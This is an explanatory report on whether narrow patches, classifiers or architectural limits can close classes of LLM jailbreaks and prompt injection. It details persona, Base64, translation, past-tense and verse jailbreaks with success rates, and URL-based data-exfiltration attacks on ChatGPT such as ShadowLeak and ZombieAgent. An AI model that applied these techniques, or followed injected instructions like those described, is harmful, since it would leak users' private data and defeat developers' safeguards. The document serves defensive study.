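# Can Narrow Safety Rules or Architectural Restrictions Close Classes of Jailbreak?

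## What a jailbreak is and what it would mean to close a class of them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Companies that offer such models try to stop them from helping with certain tasks, such as writing malware. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it helps anyway. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Kumari's *Explained* lists the common methods: wrapping the request in a role-play, disguising it with coded language or odd spellings, or approaching it gradually through a series of innocent questions.

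When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer usually patches it with a new training example, a new instruction or a filter for that kind of phrasing. Attackers then look for a variant. It matters whether such patches ever block a whole family of attacks, because the alternatives are to limit what the system connects to, what the model knows or who may use it, and each of those limits also takes something away from honest users.

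### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user. The person typing wants the forbidden output, and the developer's safeguards stand in the way.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page, and a model that processes the content follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the attack works, the model follows that instruction instead of assessing the CV for the recruiter.

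People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). Under his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. Jailbreaking targets the safety measures in the model itself, so it doesn't require this combination. His definition of prompt injection also covers a user who types hostile text into an application. When the text comes from a third party, Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* calls the attack indirect prompt injection. It matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

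Because of this difference, vetting users may help a company against jailbreaks but does nothing for the recruiter, who was honest all along.

### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any measure against harmful behaviour, and a developer can put one in five places:

- In the model's training, by rewarding refusals of harmful requests.
- In its instructions, usually the system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai service improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt.
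- In filters around the model. The usual filter is a classifier, a separate and typically smaller model that scores requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful.
- In its permissions: which tools, files and accounts the model can reach.
- In access to it. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and exploit development until it can better limit such work to "known good actors".

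Developers combine these defenses. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, access controls, safety training and after-the-fact monitoring. This makes sense as engineering, but outsiders can't easily tell which layer stopped a given attack.

The measures come in four kinds. A narrow rule targets one known technique or one form of request, such as a filter that blocks any text containing "ignore previous instructions". A broad classifier looks for a subject, so it should flag a request for ransomware whether it comes as a plain question or as a scene in a play. An architectural restriction limits how the system's parts connect, and it holds whatever the model writes. For example, software outside the model might refuse to make a payment whenever a stranger's email has influenced the payment order. A capability-level restriction limits what anyone can do with the system. The developer removes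 knowledge from the model, withholds tools, admits only certain users, or hands risky requests to a weaker model, known as a fallback.

Narrow rules and broad classifiers both have to recognise bad text, so an attacker can get past them by disguising it. The payment software in the example doesn't have to recognise an attack because it relies only on where the text came from.

### Sorting attacks by cause

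A class of vulnerability consists of all the attacks that succeed for the same underlying reason, regardless of wording. Closing a class means making every attack in it fail under stated assumptions. Making those attacks rarer or harder to carry out is worth doing, but it does not close the class.

Classifying jailbreaks by cause can group attacks that look very different. Kumari reports two common explanations for jailbreaks. The first is that developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and these aims conflict. The second is that safety training cannot cover every way of framing a request. A role-play and a translation into a rare language may both work for the second reason, in which case a filter against role-play would not remove the cause.

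A class of jailbreaks is also different from the breadth of a single jailbreak, which is what the industry's severity scales measure. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released such a scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a technique scores zero for scope if it works for only one action or target, and the maximum of three if it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyber operations. A technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak. Patching one stops a dangerous technique, but it closes a class only if it also removes the reason the technique worked.

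### SQL injection, a class with a known cure

SQL injection, an attack on conventional software, is an example of a class that engineers know how to close. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the program behind a website's search box builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a search term, the database runs it as part of the command. An attacker can read or alter the whole database this way. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, traces the flaw to "the co-mingling of database queries and user-supplied data".

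CISA and the FBI describe the obvious fix, stripping suspicious characters and keywords from the input, as "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often open to bypass. A keyword filter fails if an attacker finds even one spelling that the filter misses and the database engine accepts as a command.

With a parameterised query, by contrast, the programmer first gives the engine a command with blanks in it, and the engine fixes the command's structure. The visitor's words then go into the blanks, where the engine can treat them only as data, even if they spell out a valid command. This covers attacks nobody has thought of yet because it doesn't depend on inspecting the input for signs of attack.

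MySQL, a widely used database, introduced the technique in 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI were still urging manufacturers to use it, after attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations. David C says the flaw is now rare in websites, while the two agencies call it prevalent in software generally. Both can be right, because the technique works wherever programmers apply it, but a product that still builds queries by pasting strings together remains vulnerable.

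### Why prompt injection has no such cure so far

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

The NCSC argues that a database engine distinguishes commands from data, so the two can be kept apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all in the same way to predict what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give instructions priority, or try to detect attacks. In David C's view, all of these add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He is especially wary of blocking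 known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

His alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. If the model can always be confused, designers should use ordinary, predictable software outside the model to restrict what it can do. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

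This argument is based on how the models work, so David C hedges it. Mathematicians have proved related impossibility results, but those results rest on their own assumptions. The argument also applies only to the model itself. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to restore the missing separation in the surrounding software.

Jailbreaks look even harder to close as a class. The text of a jailbreak comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would let it through. A developer would need to separate permitted requests from forbidden ones, which depends on what the words mean.

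Some very low measured attack success rates count against this pessimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. This is a real advance, but even if the 129 were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose attacks at random.

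### What a low success rate is worth

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Suppose each try gets through with probability 1%, and suppose the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 0.99, and a hundred in a row all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

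1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries and a 63% chance in 100. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance in 100 tries falls to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. A thousand tries may not be many for a script that runs all night.

Several published tests report results for both single and repeated attempts, so the formula can be compared with those results. The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). VentureBeat took its figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The oldest test, on a model from October 2024, comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US government's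 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Target | One try | Repeated tries | Forecast if independent | Measured | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
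| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Schneier |

The measured figure is lower every time, probably because a single rate averages over easy targets and hard ones. In the extreme case, where 1% of targets always give way and 99% never do, the success rate is 1% whether the attacker tries once or a hundred times. Opus 4.6 came close to both extremes: it withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but gave way most of the time in a graphical interface. The lower figures are therefore limited reassurance, since an attacker who can choose a target will choose an easy one.

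Real attackers also learn, which raises their chance of success. CAISI first tried the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and succeeded 11% of the time. Its staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. Attackers can also do some of their practice on other models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of the attacks in a large 2025 competition also worked on models other than their original target.

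Banning accounts helps the defender by limiting how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company closes the account after ten, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before needing a new account. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls for a similar reason, since an attacker who is still refining an attack will probably cause some. Bans probably do less against prompt injection, because someone who plants text on a web page doesn't need an account with the victim's service and can practice elsewhere.

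Models still differ widely in how often attacks compromise them. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December 2026. It says it funds the tracker itself, although it also does private testing for AI laboratories. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tracker's results, 15 prompt-injection attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

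### Five tests for a defence

A claim to have closed a class has to survive five questions:

1. Does the original attack now fail?
2. Do variants of it fail, in other words, languages or formats?
3. Do adaptive attacks fail, meaning attacks that somebody designed or adjusted with this defence in view?
4. What does the defence cost harmless users?
5. On what assumptions does it hold?

Almost any patch passes the first test, even a filter for a single sentence. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of variants. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, recombined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. It found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and for about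 $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so the price for those two is above $14,200. The higher price does not show that the class is closed, and FAR.AI calls its own standard a floor.

Good results tend to shrink under adaptive attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco ran four families of automated attack on those two models in 2026. Static disguises of the request almost never worked any more, and most of the successful attacks were ones that adjusted after each refusal. Testing only with last year's prompts would therefore have made the models look safer than they were.

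The question about harmless users is needed because a filter that blocks everything would pass the first three tests. A harmless request that a guardrail blocks is a false positive, and some developers accept these on purpose. Anthropic's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. One way to measure false positives is to pair every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and score the model on both, as Scale AI's *Fortress* does.

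Parameterised queries rest on one simple assumption, that programmers use them for every query, and a manufacturer can check this by reading the code. A phrase filter depends on attackers continuing to use the phrases its author knows, and the attackers decide whether to do so.

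## Refusal training and rewording, from persona prompts to poetry

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December its users were sharing prompts that got past its refusals. Those refusals came from a late stage of training, in which OpenAI used people's ratings of the model's answers to steer it towards the kind they preferred. In the best-known prompts, users told ChatGPT to adopt a persona called DAN, short for "do anything now", and insisted at length that DAN didn't have to follow any rules.

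### DAN and the November 2023 update

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way.

The team grouped the jailbreaks by shared wording and found 131 families. Nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and people kept posting those for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger families. The original DAN family appeared on 8 January 2023 and lasted until 11 October, and Shen and colleagues suspect that continued patching ended it. These dates show how long people shared a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked.

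To measure which prompts worked, they took five examples from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They ran the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
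| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures in the first column are high because the questions included subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model mostly discussed even without a jailbreak prompt. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of the plain questions and 52% of those inside a jailbreak prompt.

In the November figures, a restricted question was answered 42% of the time on its own but only 10% of the time inside a jailbreak prompt. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions such as 1 + 1 inside the prompts that had stopped working, the new version refused those too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which apparently reacted to the jailbreak prompts and left the model's handling of the questions unchanged.

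Rewording the text around a request restored much of the success that attacks had lost after the update. Machine translation into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10% to 34%, and typos in 5% of the words raised it to 39%. The best prompt's success rate recovered to 86%. On average, an attacker needed fewer than ten rewordings to outperform the original wording.

Still, the update did more than block a list of famous prompts. The success rate of prompts from the smaller families, which few people had shared, fell from 64% to 16%, although three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. Even after rewording, the average success rate stayed well below its March level.

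### Two proposed causes

While OpenAI was patching DAN, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) examined why such prompts worked. It proposed the two causes already mentioned, conflicting aims in training and gaps in what safety training covers, and tested each with purpose-built attacks.

They called the conflict "competing objectives." A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can set the first two aims against the third. One such attack tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training rewarded following harmless instructions like this one, and once the answer has begun agreeably, a refusal is an improbable way to continue (refusals depend heavily on an answer's first words). DAN prompts work similarly. They give dense instructions about the character and demand that the answer open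 with the character's name.

Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The agreeable opening succeeded on 22%, and a version that asked only for a plain greeting succeeded on 6%. Another attack banned the usual refusal phrases and succeeded on 25%. When they reversed its rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, the rate fell to zero. The differences are in the expected direction, but 22% and 6% of 32 requests are only seven and two successes.

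Wei and colleagues call the gaps in safety training mismatched generalisation. Models learn to read from a huge, varied body of text, but developers teach refusal on a much smaller one, so a model can understand some inputs that are too unlike the refusal examples to trigger a refusal. When they encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 34% on GPT-4 and from zero to 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that fail on a weaker one. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer only because it couldn't read Base64, and 91% of its replies were irrelevant or unintelligible.

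Their tests also showed the effects of an early patch. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play prompt failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. The model also refused a harmless question inside the same prompts, much as ChatGPT would in November. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks got an answer from it, so the patch would hardly have hindered an attacker who could try other methods.

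### Other languages

In October 2023 two teams showed that ordinary translation could bypass refusal training, as Base64 had. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1% of the instructions succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are low-resource languages, meaning that little text in them is available for training. An attacker who could try each request in four such languages succeeded on 79% of requests, but on only 11% when the four languages were Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

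GPT-4's answers were often worse than those in English. It sometimes misread the request or produced nonsense, and even its usable replies were less detailed than those an English role-play prompt produced.

Yong and colleagues also gave some evidence that patching works. They retried several of the attacks from *Jailbroken* on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Base64 succeeded 0.2% of the time and the agreeable opening 2.5%, compared with 34% and 22% in Wei and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but Yong and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably acted against these attacks. The most popular role-play prompt still succeeded 56% of the time.

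Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English prompts and an average of 10.2% of the translated ones. GPT-4 averaged 6.0% on the translated prompts. These rates are much lower than those in Zulu, and the choice of languages explains a good deal of the gap. Both teams tested GPT-4 in Bengali and got almost the same rate, about 13%.

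Deng and colleagues then tried to make ChatGPT safer with additional training. They had ChatGPT generate 50 pairs of requests and answers in English from a few seed examples, about 30% of the pairs being harmful requests with safe replies, and translate the set into the nine languages. Training on the resulting 500 pairs cut ChatGPT's unsafe rate from 10.2% to 4.0%. When the attacker added an English role-play prompt to the translated request, the rate fell only from 80.9% to 60.0%. Larger shares of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on general language tests.

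They tested the repair only in languages it had covered. A later paper, *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025), describes a safety prompt, tuned on several languages together, that also helped in some languages outside its training. But Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* that safety training remains concentrated in dominant languages and hasn't kept pace with what models can do in the rest.

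### The past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a gap in refusal training using plain English rather than an unusual input such as a rare language. They asked how people had done something harmful in the past instead of how to do it. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 harmful requests this way up to 20 times, and counted a success if any version got an unsafe answer.

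On GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the success rate rose from 1% to 88%. With a single rewrite, it was 57%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Meta's small Llama-3 8B. These figures use GPT-4 to judge what counts as unsafe. A stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, put GPT-4o at 65% and Claude at 25%, so the rewrites clearly raised the success rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

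One of the models was R2D2, which its makers had trained specifically to resist GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that break refusals. Putting requests in the past tense succeeded on 98% of those sent to R2D2, the highest rate in the study, so training against GCG had given it little protection against a much simpler attack. Ready-made GCG strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o. OpenAI had therefore dealt with that attack, but GPT-4o was still vulnerable to a change of tense.

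Andriushchenko and Flammarion then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. They mixed in varying proportions of ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything.

| Refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Borderline harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
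| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is the best result for narrow patching in this history. The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned to refuse a form of request and hadn't just memorised examples. But the training mixture that completely stopped the attack also made the model refuse about a fifth of the harmless requests on similar subjects. More data would probably improve the trade-off, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion say. They didn't test the retrained model on the future tense, which had worked on 25% of requests to the original, so nobody knows whether the retraining stops even the closest variant of the attack.

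OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did no better, with attack success rates of 78% for o1-preview and 84% for o1-mini. However, many of their answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. A filter in front of these models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Verse

By late 2025 developers had had three years of practice at training models to refuse, but harmful requests reworded as poetry still often got unsafe answers. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems in English and Italian and sent each one once to 25 models from nine providers. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and OpenAI's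 GPT-5 nano to none.

Twenty poems are a small sample, and they may overstate the attack's success because their writers were motivated to make it work. A second test provides better evidence. The team had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into verse by one fixed procedure, then tested the same models as before on both versions. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, and it rose by between 25 and 45 percentage points in all 12 categories of harm. The title calls the attack universal in the sense that it worked across subjects and providers, though to very different degrees.

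| Provider | Prose | Verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The study's tables are a better source for its numbers than its text, which doesn't always agree with them. Verse raises success rates by up to three times according to the introduction and by up to 18 times according to the abstract. The tables support the larger figure, but only for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The text also puts Anthropic's models at 45–55% on the handwritten poems, while the table puts them at 10–45%.

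Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked a sample. The judge models could mark an answer unsafe simply for going along with the request, so some of the successful jailbreaks may have been of little use to a criminal. Bisconti and colleagues tested the target models with default settings and no additional filters. They proposed no fix, so there is no figure for the effect of training on poems.

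The low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic matter as much as the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was safer in verse than in prose, at 0.6% against 2.3%. Whatever these two companies did held up fairly well against verse, which, as far as outsiders know, they hadn't prepared for. Refusal training can therefore generalise, and the differences between providers show that the result depends heavily on how a company does it.

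### How well the two causes fit

Mismatched generalisation fits the general pattern. A new form gets through, a developer adds examples of it to the training data, the form stops working, and attackers find another. The past-tense repair is the clearest example. The theory also accounts for why smaller models sometimes resisted better. Among OpenAI's models, the success rate of the handwritten poems fell from 10% on GPT-5 to 5% on GPT-5 mini and zero on GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo had been safe from Base64 attacks because it couldn't work out what the encoded prompts were asking for.

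The mismatch explanation is much weaker as a forecast. Nobody could have used it to predict that Italian would be safe on GPT-4 and Zulu wouldn't, or that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would comply with 53% of past-tense requests but only 5% of future-tense ones. Such predictions would require measuring how far a form of request is from the refusal examples, which the companies keep private. Wei and colleagues admit that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Without such a measurement, it is easy to call any successful rewording a mismatch after the fact.

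The success of past-tense rewording may not be purely a case of mismatch. Summaries of o1's reasoning often included a note that a request might be harmful, followed by a decision to answer because the question was about history. In these cases, o1 detected the possible harm but responded to it wrongly. Many questions about past crimes are legitimate, and a historian and a bomb-maker can ask the same one. More training examples can change which requests a model refuses, but the over-refusals in the table suggest that they can't easily make it refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest.

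The competing objectives theory is less hopeful for patching, because the conflict lies in what developers train for and no list of examples removes it. Deng and colleagues' repair is consistent with this, since it cut unsafe answers to plain translations by about three fifths, but by only about a quarter when a role-play prompt pushed the model to comply. Claude v1.3 is evidence against the theory because it resisted every role-play prompt in the study. However, it did so by refusing harmless questions as well, which looks more like avoiding the conflict than settling it.

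Neither explanation is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still not sufficiently understood.

Both causes imply that combinations of techniques are harder to stop than single ones, and this prediction has held up well. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal phrases and Base64 succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests separately, and on 56% together. On Claude v1.3, the opening had no effect alone, but the combination succeeded on 66% of requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks built from techniques that a model resists individually. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks of 2026 also recombined documented techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so training against each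 one separately covers a small part of what an attacker can try.

### The same forms on current models

The results on DAN, translation and the past tense all come from models of 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date. Current models do far better against the oldest forms. In Franco's 2026 tests, six fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play and Base64, produced 80 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Even allowing for different requests and judges, these rates are far below those of 2023. An old prompt copied from a website today will almost certainly fail on these two models.

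Anthropic's current production classifiers also block most of the 28 jailbreaks that *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested on five Claude models. The study's main finding is that jailbreaks can now leave a model's abilities almost intact. They used to make answers worse, as translation into Zulu did with GPT-4, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort answered the study's biology questions almost as well when jailbroken. The jailbreaks that still work are therefore more useful to an attacker than they used to be.

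The evidence is thinner for the other forms. Franco didn't test translation, tense or verse. Nobody seems to have published results of the past-tense test on a 2026 model, and the models in the poetry study date from 2025 or earlier. Given the publicity, developers have very likely trained on both forms since then, but that is a guess.

Franco did test persuasion, in which another model rewrites the request once to give it a respectable reason, such as research or fiction. This is the current technique most similar to the rewordings in this history. It succeeded on 3.0% of 7,826 requests to Opus 4.8, 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, and 7.6% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so he stands by the increase but not its exact size. He also tested the models without the filters and monitoring used in a finished product.

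If he is right, Anthropic's update made the model more vulnerable to persuasion while improving it elsewhere. When the attacker could keep adjusting the prompt, Fable 5.1 complied with 5.5% of child-safety requests, against 10.2% for Fable 5. Fable 5's overall score was also good partly because it returned an answer to only 56% of the adversarial prompts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the prompts they had answered, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 complied with the adjusting attacker at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%.

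## ChatGPT's rules for opening links, 2023 to 2026

Rewording can defeat refusal training because the model has to judge what a text means. OpenAI has also tried to protect ChatGPT's users with rules about which web addresses ChatGPT may open, which looks much simpler to judge. These rules defend against prompt injection, where the user is the victim, and researchers have been finding ways around them since 2023.

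A web address can carry data. When a program requests an address, it sends the full address to the website's server, which usually logs it. If an attacker gets a model to request an address on the attacker's site that ends with the user's home town, the attacker can read the town in the log. Willison (2026) calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. People want assistants to read email and browse the web, and an assistant that does both has all three.

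### Images and the first link check

Images were the first way to leak text from a ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT can put a picture in its answer by writing the picture's address in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and the user's browser then fetches the picture without a click. Injected instructions could make the model include part of the conversation in that address, so the browser would send that text to the server hosting the picture.

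Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this to OpenAI in early April 2023. He recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that there was little interest in fixing it. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and in May 2023 Microsoft applied a browser policy that generally stopped outside images from loading.

OpenAI released a narrower fix in December 2023. Before displaying an image, the web version of ChatGPT sent the image's address to a service called url_safe, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for this check. Willison (2023) found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI checked images one by one instead of blocking all external images.

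Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* records that the check had gaps from its first day. It blocked a URL that contained an email address, but Rehberger could still send text one character at a time, using a separate image URL for each character. Nine of the 36 letters and digits he tried got through, and he could not tell why. The iPhone app had no check.

In December 2024 the security firm Tenable reported another gap in url_safe, which approved every link at bing.com, including Bing links that redirect to other sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists five requests for an update between January and March 2025 that received no reply, and Tenable published with the problem unresolved. Its later report, *HackedGPT* (2025), demonstrates the bypass on ChatGPT 5.

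ChatGPT's browsing tool was a second way for user data to leak, and OpenAI had a separate rule for it. According to *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024), ChatGPT would open an address only if it appeared directly in the prompt, so the model couldn't compose one containing the user's data. Schwartzman got round this by listing several addresses and having the model pick one according to the user's age. In a stronger version, he sent a postal code digit by digit. He reported the problem through OpenAI's bug programme, which deemed it not applicable.

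### ShadowLeak and the ban on altered addresses

A year later, researchers at the security company Radware found that Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources on its own, would still compose such addresses. Either OpenAI had never applied the 2024 rule to Deep Research, or it had since dropped the rule.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions in text too small or too pale to notice. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions, collects names and addresses from other emails, and requests the attacker's web address with those details attached. The victim doesn't click on anything. Because the request comes from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's computer, an employer monitoring its own network doesn't see it.

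A simple instruction with a plain web address worked about half the time. Radware says the success rate rose considerably when the email sounded urgent and the web address resembled a staff-records check, but it gives no figure. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

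OpenAI then forbade ChatGPT to alter addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that ChatGPT would open an address only as it had received it and refused to add anything, even when explicitly told to. Radware doesn't date the change, but it probably came with the August patch. This sensible but limited rule stopped ShadowLeak and any variant that encoded or translated the data before adding it to the address.

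On 26 September 2025 Zvika Babo of Radware reported an attack called ZombieAgent. The attacker's email supplies a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spells out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. This doesn't break the rule, because ChatGPT never alters an address. Babo claimed a 100% success rate for an improved version but didn't say how many times he had run it. Bugcrowd, the company that handles bug reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack by 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* confirms.

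ZombieAgent got past another narrow rule. ChatGPT has a memory that persists between conversations, and an attacker who can write to it can make a theft recur. OpenAI had therefore stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the mailbox afterwards, so Radware planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email before every answer.

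### Why the ban failed

Even if the attacker wrote every address that ChatGPT can open, the attacker can learn something about the private data from which one it opens, because ChatGPT can make that choice depend on the data. The ban relied on the plausible idea that an attacker could learn nothing new from addresses they had written themselves.

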